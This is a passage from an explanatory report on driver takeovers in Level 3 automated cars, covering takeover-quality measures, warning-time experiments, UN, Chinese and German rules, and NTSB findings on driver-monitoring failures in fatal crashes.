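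Experiments in real traffic with people who are allowed to look away from the road are still rare and small. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors supervise a car with staged Level 3 automation in real traffic jams in 2025. They thought aloud as they did so and responded to takeover requests. The study aimed to help licensing organisations judge whether a driver is competent to use such a system. Assessors who train driving examiners are about as unlike ordinary motorists as Google's test drivers were, so their responses are a poor guide to how long the owner of a new Level 3 car will take to respond to the first request.

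## How well do people control the vehicle after they take over?

Takeover quality covers the braking, swerving and lane changing that follow the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers do not agree on how to measure it. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and listed 17 kinds of quality measure. They found that this variety makes results hard to combine, as did Cao, Zhou and colleagues in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. Six measures matter most here.

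| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | the smallest value of distance to the obstacle divided by closing speed | a panicked stop can score well |
| Peak acceleration | the hardest braking or swerving | hard braking is sometimes the right response |
| Lane deviation | how much the car wanders within its lane | moving over to give an obstacle more room counts as wandering |
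| Crash rate | the share of drivers who hit something | a small group may have no crashes by luck |
| Mirror and shoulder checks | whether the driver looked before changing lanes | a glance does not show what the driver took in |
| The driver's own rating | how safe or satisfied the driver felt | a confident driver may rate a poor takeover highly |

Crash rate is closest to what people care about, but only seven of the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed report it, while 16 report sideways acceleration. Crash rate also depends heavily on the scene. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that simulators let researchers reproduce risky situations they could not test in reality. An experimenter can therefore make crashes common or rare by moving the obstacle.

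Minimum time to collision and peak acceleration can rank the same two drivers in opposite orders. Suppose a man and a woman in the motorway example both make their first input 3 seconds after the request, when the crash is 133 metres ahead. He brakes at 8 m/s², near the tyres' limit, and stops 64 metres short. His time to collision never falls below about 4 seconds, because at first his speed and the gap shrink in about the same proportion. She changes lanes smoothly over 2.5 seconds. Her time to collision has dropped to 1.5 seconds when she reaches the next lane, but her sideways acceleration peaks at only about 3.5 m/s². He does better on minimum time to collision, and she does better on peak acceleration. His stop may have been the more dangerous response if a lorry was following him closely, which neither measure takes into account.

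### Five seconds against seven

The 2.10 and 2.89 seconds quoted earlier come from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). Its 32 participants, all BMW employees, did a visual search task in a moving-base simulator while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. A vehicle ahead hid a crash in the right-hand lane, then swerved away as the request came, leaving drivers 5 or 7 seconds to respond. The middle lane was empty, but drivers had to look to know that. Another group drove the same road by hand and got no alert.

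| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time after automation | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left after the first input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Mean peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 5 seconds to take over acted sooner than those given 7 but generally did worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and three of the 15 stopped needlessly or swerved on to the hard shoulder. Drivers given 7 seconds waited about 0.8 seconds longer before acting, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

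The experiment does not show that the shorter budget made the driving harsher, because the difference in peak acceleration between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about 1.7 m/s² gentler to 4 m/s² harsher for the 5-second group. With 28 drivers in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a large effect.

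The contrast with manual driving is much clearer. Drivers who took over with a 7-second budget had about 4.1 seconds left after their first input, slightly more than manual drivers in the 5-second condition, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high. A shortage of time therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and Gold and colleagues attribute the rest to drivers having to orient themselves after being out of the loop. The manual group was small, with only five drivers in the 5-second condition, one of whom moved before the crash was visible.

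Other evidence supports the view that a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harder acceleration, more variable lane position and moderately more crashes. Drivers would not necessarily do better by waiting, since a tight deadline can cause both the short takeover times and the rough driving.

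In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) pooled 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair takeovers. Shi and Bengler (2022) note that they included only Level 3 automation, unlike Zhang and colleagues. McDonald and colleagues cite several experiments in which short budgets led to more crashes, harder braking and less steady steering, so the effect probably exists, but its size seems to depend on the scene and the measure used.

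Weaver and DeLucia were more confident that non-driving tasks make takeovers worse, especially tasks that compete with driving for the same resources, such as reading, which takes up the eyes. Measuring takeover time can fail to reveal this harm. According to the website Visual Expert, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that non-driving tasks slightly worsened drivers' sideways control but did not change how soon they put their hands on the wheel. Weaver and DeLucia also found that giving drivers extra information during the takeover had not helped, at least in the forms researchers had tried.

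### After the first input

A driver who has passed the crash scene may still be driving badly. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) use the title phrase to mean poorer manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation. Peak acceleration is a poor way to track recovery because it reflects only the most extreme moment. Merat and colleagues (2014) counted rapid steering corrections and recorded lane position and speed. Like Bainbridge's out-of-practice operators, drivers who have lost their feel for the car and the road keep correcting, where others can steer with a few smooth movements.

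Drivers also have to regain awareness of the traffic around them, and one glance in the mirror can show where a motorcycle is but not how fast it is going. Suppose a driver at 120 km/h looks in the mirror 1.5 seconds after the takeover request and sees a motorcycle 40 metres behind in the next lane. The gap is ample if the motorcycle is also doing 120, but at 160 it will draw level 3.6 seconds later, which is 5.1 seconds after the request. A lane change that starts 3 seconds after the request and ends at 5.5 seconds would put the car in its path.

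In a simulator experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues (2018), drivers' situation awareness increased when they had more time to take over. But drivers don't always use the extra time to look around. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority of drivers in Gold and colleagues' study checked the blind spot over their shoulder, and the researchers concluded that a vehicle there could have led to accidents in either group.

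### The Delft experiment

Evidence is mixed on whether better awareness improves driving after a takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. Jia, Huang and Du (2024) found that greater awareness did not necessarily improve takeover quality, and Agrawal and Peeta (2021) found that mental stress worsened quality while awareness before the takeover made no significant difference.

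Liang, Kästle and colleagues therefore compared awareness with spare capacity, which is how capable a driver feels of handling the task minus how demanding the task seems. Their 57 drivers each took over nine times in a fixed simulator at Delft, with a 7-second time budget at 100 km/h. The scenarios combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task, in which drivers watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. After each takeover, drivers answered questions about their awareness, capacity and performance. Eye-tracking glasses also measured awareness and capacity.

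The researchers trained a model that combines many small decision trees to predict ten measures of takeover performance. They first gave it only the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style, and then added awareness or spare capacity. The table shows how much each addition reduced the typical prediction error (the root mean square error).

| Prediction | Adding awareness | Adding spare capacity |
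|---|---|---|
| Time to press the manual-mode button | 9.2% | not significant |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | not significant |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Driver's rating of the risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Driver's satisfaction with the takeover | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Largest steering angle | not significant | 10.0% |
| Peak acceleration | not significant | 13.9% |
| Peak deceleration | not significant | 13.1% |

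Awareness mainly helped predict how soon drivers looked up and pressed the button, while spare capacity helped predict how smoothly they drove. Drivers with less spare capacity steered further and braked harder. Neither significantly improved predictions of the other two measures, minimum time to collision and whether drivers thought they had enough time.

The drivers' own ratings of their takeovers were not a reliable guide to quality. The most satisfied drivers tended to check their mirrors only briefly, consider themselves skilled and accept risk. All the drivers had 7 seconds to take over, and their opinions on whether that was enough depended mostly on their personal characteristics. Men, older drivers and more impulsive drivers were more likely to want longer.

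Mirror checks are also ambiguous. Gold and colleagues treated a lack of them as a fault, but in the Delft experiment drivers who spent longer looking in the side mirrors also tended to steer and brake more sharply. Long looks may mean that a driver is struggling to understand the traffic, so researchers cannot tell a struggling driver from a careful one by counting mirror checks.

Spare capacity looks more useful in these results than it would be in a car. Drivers rated it after the takeover, so those who had just braked hard had reason to call the task difficult, and the rating may partly be a result of rough driving. The eye-tracking measures also cover the takeover itself, so neither measure would be available when a car has to determine when to issue a request. The automated stretches lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, too short for drivers to get far out of the loop. The analysis also leaves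 out 16 takeovers in which drivers took control early or forgot to press the mode button. Turning the wheel without realising that the car is still in automated mode is a serious error, and excluding such cases makes the drivers' performance look better than it was.

### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

In both experiments, drivers received a request to take over. In a silent failure they receive none, and McDonald and colleagues list such failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time. A supervising driver who is watching the road ought to cope best with a silent failure.

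Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers supervising automation in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes with highly reliable automation, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent this either. With so few drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could plausibly be from 19 to 39 per cent, but even 19 per cent would be too high to rely on driver supervision as a safeguard.

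These drivers were already watching the road and were not busy with another task. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not understand the need to act because they expected the car to deal with the object. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car may have influenced them more than the researchers' instructions. But some drivers may have misjudged the object instead of the car. A person who thinks a garbage bag is harmless might drive into it in any vehicle.

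Trust is another possible explanation for the crashes. An expectation is about a particular event, such as whether the car will brake for this bag, whereas trust is a broader willingness to depend on the car. The two usually go together, but a driver can trust a car on motorways and still know that it ignores small objects. If trust was the cause, the drivers who crashed should have trusted the car more before the obstacle appeared than those who didn't. Ratings collected afterwards are a weak test, because hitting something is likely to change a driver's opinion of the car.

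McDonald and colleagues favour a type of model that describes the driver's decision as evidence accumulation. In such a model, a driver gathers signs of danger over time and acts once they add up to a threshold. One sign is how fast an obstacle's image grows in the driver's eye. For an obstacle of width W at distance d, approached at speed v, the rate is roughly

growth of the visual angle ≈ W × v / d²

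A stationary car 1.8 metres wide, approached at 120 km/h, grows in the driver's view by about 0.06 degrees per second when it is 7 seconds away and by about 0.8 degrees per second when it is 2 seconds away. The visual evidence of an approaching collision is therefore weak until little time is left. A bag a third as wide grows a third as fast at the same distance and speed. A driver may look straight at either object and not have enough evidence to react until it is too late.

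Comparisons with manual driving give this account some support. McDonald and colleagues found that takeover time rises by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second of time budget, and they cite a rise of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in rear-end emergencies during manual driving. Drivers taking over from automation seem to respond to danger much as manual drivers do, but later.

Evidence accumulation alone does not explain that delay. A driver who expects the car to brake may need stronger evidence before acting, so expectation and slow accumulation may be parts of the same explanation. Researchers could test this by having the automation brake for earlier obstacles with some drivers but not others, then presenting every driver with the same stationary car at the same distance. If expectation matters, drivers who saw the automation brake should respond later or crash more often. Asking drivers to rate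 their trust before the stationary car appears would show whether trust helps predict their responses beyond the effect of the earlier braking.

Victor and colleagues advise manufacturers either to build automation that does not rely on the driver or to make sure the driver unmistakably understands that it is an assistance system and needs an active driver. The second option is hard, since some drivers in their study crashed despite explicit instructions. It probably requires a car that makes the driver do part of the driving throughout the journey.

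## How much warning should a driver get?

Researchers who have tested this experimentally recommend giving drivers anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds of warning. Liang and colleagues list eleven of these experiments in their review. The last column of the table below uses their method, subtracting the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget.

| Experiment | Speed | Budgets tried | Recommended | Recommended minus takeover time |
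|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues (2013) | 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | at least 7 s | 4.1 s |
| Mok and colleagues (2015) | 72 km/h | 2, 5, 8 s | 5 s | no takeover time reported |
| Melcher and colleagues (2015) | 100 km/h | 10 s | 10 s | 6.5 s |
| Körber and colleagues (2016) | 120 km/h | 7 s | more than 7 s | 3.9 s |
| Clark and Feng (2017) | 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 5.6 s |
| Wan and Wu (2018) | not given | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 s | 10 s | 7.5 s |
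| Du and colleagues (2020) | 130 km/h | 4, 7 s | 7 s | 4.5 s |
| Dogan and colleagues (2021) | 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 8 s | 5.2 s |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 7 s | 5.2 s |
| Shahini and colleagues (2023) | 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | at least 8 s | 5.6 s |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 15 s | 11.9 s |

The last column averages 6.00 seconds, and the corresponding takeover times average 2.65 seconds. In the formula from the motorway example, the time budget is the takeover time plus a buffer, so the buffer would be much larger than the takeover time. Liang and colleagues suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

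The 6.00-second average largely reflects which budgets the experimenters chose to test. In six of the eleven experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, and two others tested only one budget. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not whether 9 would be better still. Only Mok, Wan and Wu, and Shahini and their colleagues tested a budget longer than the shortest one they found acceptable.

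The average buffer also depends heavily on one study, and falls to 5.34 seconds without Wu and colleagues' 15 seconds. Three of the recommendations are minimums ("at least 7", "more than 7" and "at least 8"), but the calculation treats them as exact, which tends to make the average too low.

These figures hardly support Liang and colleagues' further inference that drivers prefer longer buffers when their takeover times are longer. Across the ten experiments that report a takeover time, the correlation between takeover time and buffer is about 0.23, and without Wu and colleagues' data it is about −0.06. The researchers also based their recommendations on their own criteria, not on drivers' preferences. Wan and Wu, for instance, wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and recommended 10 seconds.

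Differences in speed do not explain the conflicting recommendations either. According to the review, Tanshi and Söffker found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Yet the two experiments in the table with the lowest speeds led to recommendations of at least 8 seconds and 15 seconds.

### Can a warning come too early?

Liang and colleagues propose that, for a driver with a given takeover time, the outcome follows an inverted U as the time budget grows, improving to a peak and then declining gently. Past the peak the takeover is still safe but inefficient, and a driver who sees nothing wrong on the road may take the request for a false alarm and put off responding. They put no numbers on the curve and offer it as a starting point for experiments.

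The idea that short time budgets impair takeovers has reasonable support, although Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis found only weak evidence for it. The best estimate of where the danger starts comes from a 2021 experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, which compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds; 4 seconds came out best. The Delft group has given two different reasons for that result. In its review, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate. In its paper on adaptive budgets, every takeover succeeded and participants liked 4 seconds most. The figure needs some caution because it may reflect preference rather than safety.

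There is much less evidence that a warning can come too early. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and found that safety stopped improving but did not decline. Huang and Pitts raised the worry about false alarms, but did not test budgets longer than 7 seconds. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues on systems that give two warnings. Drivers were most satisfied with an interval of 7 seconds, and at 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task. This result may not apply to a single request. By contrast, the older people in Yin and Pan's 2020 study preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

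The position of the peak also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Liang and colleagues want to combine safety, comfort and efficiency into one score, and they leave the weights to designers or drivers' preferences. A designer who cares only about crashes might find that more time eventually stops helping but never makes things worse, while one who also gives weight to annoyance will find a peak, perhaps quite an early one. So it is much better established that a very short budget is unsafe than that a long one does harm.

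### Fitting the budget to the driver

A car could avoid the drawbacks of a fixed time budget by predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) investigates how large that buffer should be.

The researchers varied the traffic and a memory task, as in the Delft study of spare capacity, and the data are probably the same. Drivers always had a 7-second time budget. After each takeover, they used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

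Heavier traffic made all six outcomes worse. Drivers were less satisfied, felt more at risk and more pressed for time, braked and steered harder, and came closer to a collision. The memory task also lowered satisfaction, raised the sense of risk and shortened the minimum time to collision, but it did not significantly change how hard drivers braked or steered.

The researchers then divided the buffer in two. The safety buffer runs from the driver's first deliberate input until the evasive manoeuvre is finished, and the comfort buffer is the rest. In the motorway example these are 2.5 and 1.5 seconds. Drivers used about the same safety buffer whatever the traffic or the memory task. Those who finished in under a second drove poorly, apparently because they were rushing, so Liang and colleagues set 1 second as a minimum. The only significant effect of the comfort buffer was that drivers with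 4 seconds of it braked less abruptly.

Total buffers of 5 to 6 seconds went with the best results on nearly every measure, but the experiment didn't assign those buffers. Every driver had 7 seconds, so a driver with a 6-second buffer had taken over in 1 second, and one with a 2-second buffer had taken 5. The comparison is therefore between fast and slow takeovers, and fast ones probably happened more often in light traffic or among more capable drivers. It can't show that a slow driver would have done better with more time. The 7-second limit also left almost no room for buffers longer than 6 seconds, so the experiment couldn't show their effect. The paper's conclusion that the benefit levels off after 5 seconds rests on the similarity of the 5-second and 6-second groups.

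The slider answers are more useful, because they concern budgets the drivers did not have. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who had taken longer wanted more. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to the typical answers:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

According to this line, a driver who takes 2 seconds to take over would prefer a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes 4 seconds would prefer about 9.6. The line fits closely (R² = 0.95), but it was fitted to group medians, and individuals differ far more. Because the slope is less than 1, the preferred buffer shrinks slightly as takeover time grows, which is the opposite of what the review inferred from its eleven experiments.

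For a car, Liang and colleagues simplify this into a rule. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. They suggest that people who respond within 3 seconds often do so hastily and want a larger margin to compensate. But the rule gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds a budget of 9.35 seconds, and a slightly slower driver, at 3.1, only 8.40. The line above would avoid this problem.

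The researchers checked the rule by comparing its budgets with the ones drivers had said they wanted. The rule's average error was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget, and its root mean square error was 16 per cent smaller. This is a weak test because the same drivers' answers were used both to produce the rule and to check it. Most of those drivers also wanted more than 7 seconds, so almost any longer budget would have matched their wishes better. A fixed 9-second budget would have been a fairer comparison. If it did as well as the rule, the improvement would come from giving everyone more time, and the prediction would add nothing.

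Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet driven with the adaptive budget. They also limit it to situations where the car has some choice about when to issue the request. If another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car has to respond at once. A longer budget also may not compensate for a difficult scene. Jin and colleagues, whose work Liang's paper cites, found that heavy traffic made drivers' braking and acceleration more abrupt with both 7-second and 10-second budgets.

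### Ten seconds in the rules

Regulators have instead specified what the car must do if the driver is late. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, calls the takeover request a transition demand. The car keeps driving after it issues the demand. If the driver does not take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz also gave drivers 10 seconds, according to the paper on adaptive budgets.

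A 10-second warning is at least as long as every recommendation in the Delft table except Wu and colleagues' 15 seconds, counting the three open-ended ones at their minimum. On the lognormal assumption used earlier, about 1 in 3,000 of Körber and colleagues' younger drivers in heavy traffic would have needed more than 10 seconds, compared with 1 in 90 who would have needed more than 7. That extrapolates a long way from a small group of alert people, and a drowsy driver could easily be slower.

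Laboratory time budgets also end at the crash, while the 10 seconds in Regulation 157 end when the car may start to stop by itself. The slowest driver in Eriksson and colleagues' motorway test took 15.41 seconds to take over. That would have meant a collision in most simulator experiments, but under the regulation the car would have been slowing down. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and it cannot count on detecting every obstacle from that far away. A crash scene may appear only 7 seconds ahead, for example. The regulation therefore also requires the system to brake or steer in an emergency when a collision is imminent, whether or not the driver has responded.

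A broader UN framework for automated driving is on its way, consisting of a global technical regulation and a separate UN Regulation, No. 185, which the UN's vehicle forum approved at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

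The new framework mostly does without fixed thresholds. According to session reports collected in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, similarly describes the March draft of the global regulation as setting no quantitative performance requirements. The forum amended the fallback requirements in June, but if this approach survived, a manufacturer will have to justify its own time budget where Regulation 157 supplies a number.

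The framework requires the car to continuously present certain information to the fallback user, the person expected to take over. GlobalAutoRegs records that the Netherlands, Britain and a European road safety group proposed guidance interpreting this as enough information to enable the user to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour. A proposal from SAE International would make clear that having a fallback user does not lower the standard for stopping. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), features with and without such a user must both aim to stop in a safe place once they leave the conditions they were designed for.

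The regulation calls for "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that the guidance no longer mention the number of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size, and instead encourage manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios. This could matter a good deal for slow drivers, because a small test will usually miss the slowest ones and the revised wording would not oblige a manufacturer to look for them. The guidance is not binding, and officials were still revising it in November.

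China's standard GB 44721-2026 is more specific about the stop. Its requirements, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user fails to take over, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights and let the person intervene at any point, and the system can't be used again until somebody restarts the vehicle. These duties go further than a February draft, which required the car to pull over and stop, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

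A Level 3 car in China must also monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), an article by a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Neither summary gives a minimum number of seconds. A roadside stop is safer than one in a live lane, but it is harder for a car that has just reached its limits, since it may have to cross a lane of traffic to get there.

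### Who is liable?

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed the driver of a Level 3 car to turn their attention away from the traffic while the system is driving, provided they stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without undue delay when the system requests it or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. The person who activated the system still counts as the driver while it is in control.

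If the car hits somebody while it is driving itself, its registered keeper is liable regardless of fault, and in practice the keeper's insurer pays. The law presumes that the driver was also at fault, but a driver who was reading, as the law permits, should be able to show otherwise. This defence should still hold in the first seconds after a takeover request, but it gets much weaker once the driver has had a fair chance to respond and has not. After taking over, the driver is responsible for mistakes as in any other car. At every stage, a victim or an insurer may also have a claim against the manufacturer if a defect, such as a late request, caused the crash.

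"Without undue delay" sets no fixed time limit, so a court could decide that a particular driver who took 8 seconds should have reacted sooner, even though Regulation 157 allows 10 before the car may start to stop. Liang and colleagues foresee similar arguments over budget length. After a crash with a generous budget, the manufacturer could blame the driver for being slow, and the driver could reply that years of generous warnings had encouraged complacency. German law requires the car to record when control changes hands and when the system requests a takeover, so a court would at least know how many seconds the driver had.

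Chinese law is less settled. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with language models and marked as not authoritative, reports that the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on 7 September 2026 that leaves compensation to the Civil Code and the existing traffic law. The opinion preserves claims against manufacturers and sellers for defects and lets courts order manufacturers to hand over driving records. The guide mentions no separate rule for the seconds between a takeover request and the takeover. A revision of the traffic law, with nine articles on automated vehicles, was still before the legislature in the autumn.

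### Level 3 on the market

Few drivers have been able to test any of these rules. In early 2026 Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, and BMW dropped its own, both citing weak demand and high costs. These decisions are weak evidence of how well customers took over, since drivers who found takeovers easy could still have decided that a system limited to certain motorways was not worth the price. Warning time may add to the cost, though, because a car that has to keep driving safely for 10 seconds after reaching a limit, and then stop by itself, probably needs backup sensors, brakes and steering that a Level 2 car can do without.

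General Motors and Ford have announced systems for 2028 that would let drivers look away from the road. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, reports that two Level 3 models received conditional approval in China in 2025. It quotes Ji Xuehong, an academic who studies the car industry, as expecting Level 3 to reach large scale between the second half of 2026 and 2027. China's national planners aim to have vehicles with automated driving functions in large-scale use by 2030.

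The European retreat also hurts research, because fewer ordinary owners are now answering real takeover requests. Such owners would supply evidence that simulators cannot, including on the rare, slow responses. The UN working group plans to propose amendments to its new rules by January 2028 and again by January 2029, and most of the road data available by then may come from China.

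## Can a system tell whether the person is ready?

A car can adapt its warning to the driver only if it can estimate readiness, the driver's current ability to take over safely in the time available. China will soon require new Level 3 models to monitor readiness. Sensors track a driver's hands and eyes fairly well, but a system can only infer from these signs whether the driver understands the traffic. In two fatal crashes in 2024, a monitoring system rated the driver attentive until the car hit a stationary vehicle.

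### What the sensors show

Readiness has a physical, a visual and a cognitive part. A physically ready driver sits facing forward with free hands, within reach of the wheel and pedals. A visually ready driver is looking at whatever matters on the road. A cognitively ready driver understands the traffic and expects to have to act.

| Signal | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | physical readiness to steer | a hand can rest on the wheel while its owner reads |
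| Seat position and posture | physical readiness to reach the controls | a driver can sit upright and be absorbed in a film |
| Head pose | roughly where the driver is looking | the eyes can point somewhere else |
| Gaze | visual readiness | a phone may be in the line of sight, or the driver may look without taking anything in |
| Eyelids | drowsiness, if they close often or for long | open eyes do not rule out alcohol or a wandering mind |
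| Heart rate | effort or stress, and so perhaps cognitive readiness | a quarrel on the phone can raise it as much as heavy traffic |

Physical readiness is the easiest part to sense, and it clearly affects takeover time, as it did for the drivers who had to put down a magazine. Cognitive readiness is much harder to sense. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though their eyes were on the obstacle and their hands were on the wheel.

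Some signals also disappear when the automation is on. For example, Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from irregular steering, but it works only while the driver is steering.

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) define driver involvement as the share of a driver's mental, perceptual and physical resources available for driving. They have not yet tested their framework, *DEV*. They say that a system can estimate this share but not measure it. One approach they suggest comes from the theory of Minimum Required Attention, which counts drivers as attentive if they have taken in enough information for the situation, whatever else they are doing. A driver who glances at a phone on an empty road may therefore be attentive, while one who changes lanes without checking the mirror is inattentive, even if they were staring at the road ahead.

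To apply the theory, a car would have to work out what the driver needs to see. It could do this for a motorcycle that its sensors are tracking. But in a silent failure, the car has not recognised the hazard, so it cannot check whether the driver has.

### Three crashes with a person meant to be watching

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber employed the woman in the driver's seat to watch and take over if needed, but the NTSB's 2019 report found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path. The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any driver to respond. A camera was filming the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the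 recordings, and it had stopped sending a second operator some months earlier.

The cars in the 2024 crashes did check their drivers continuously. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks gaze and head position. If the driver looks away for 5 seconds straight, the car issues an alert. If the driver remains inattentive, the alerts become more urgent, and finally the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop. A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the 5-second timer.

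In San Antonio, Texas, one of these cars hit a stationary Honda at about 120 km/h and killed its driver. The record of the Ford driver's gaze covers the last 5 seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of 1 second while the car travelled about 167 metres. The system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, because each glance at the road restarted the timer. The system had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

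The vehicle's records show that neither the car nor the driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda. Whether the car sounded a collision warning is unknown, because the module that would have recorded one stored no data from the crash. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the car's cruise control by design does not slow for vehicles that it has never detected moving, because Ford was concerned about false detections and needless braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit, so the driver may not have known that they were the main safeguard against an ordinary hazard.

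A week later in Philadelphia, another driver hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and two people died. The system recorded her gaze as on the road for the full 5 seconds before impact. A photograph from the monitoring camera shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone, the system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time.

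The driver in the Philadelphia crash had also been drinking. The NTSB's probable cause includes alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone. Ford did not design the camera system to detect impairment. Perfect gaze tracking might have brought her eyes back to the road, but she would still have been unfit to drive.

The NTSB recommended that Ford detect short distractions that add up over time, distinguish real looks at the road from looks at a phone, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away from the road. It asked NHTSA to require all new cars with Level 2 systems to have driver monitoring that can minimise disengagement, complacency and misuse. It also repeated an earlier call for technology that detects alcohol impairment in drivers. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already requires detection of repeated glances for its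 top ratings.

These investigations show two ways a monitor can fail, but not how often it fails, because nobody has a comparable count of drivers who responded to the same alerts in time.

### From sensor readings to a forecast

A better monitor would keep a running estimate of the driver's state. Ríos Insua and colleagues include one in the simulated system that issues warnings as a car nears its limits. It treats the driver's true state, such as aware, distracted or sleepy, as hidden, and works in short steps of perhaps half a second:

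1. The car records readings from the driver, such as head position and blinks, and from the road.
2. It forecasts the driver's state from the previous estimate and from the road, since a sudden obstacle may itself rouse a driver.
3. It corrects the forecast with the new readings, using Bayes' rule.
4. It repeats the forecast for several steps ahead, without new readings, to cover at least the driver's reaction time and a safety buffer. Ten steps would cover 5 seconds.
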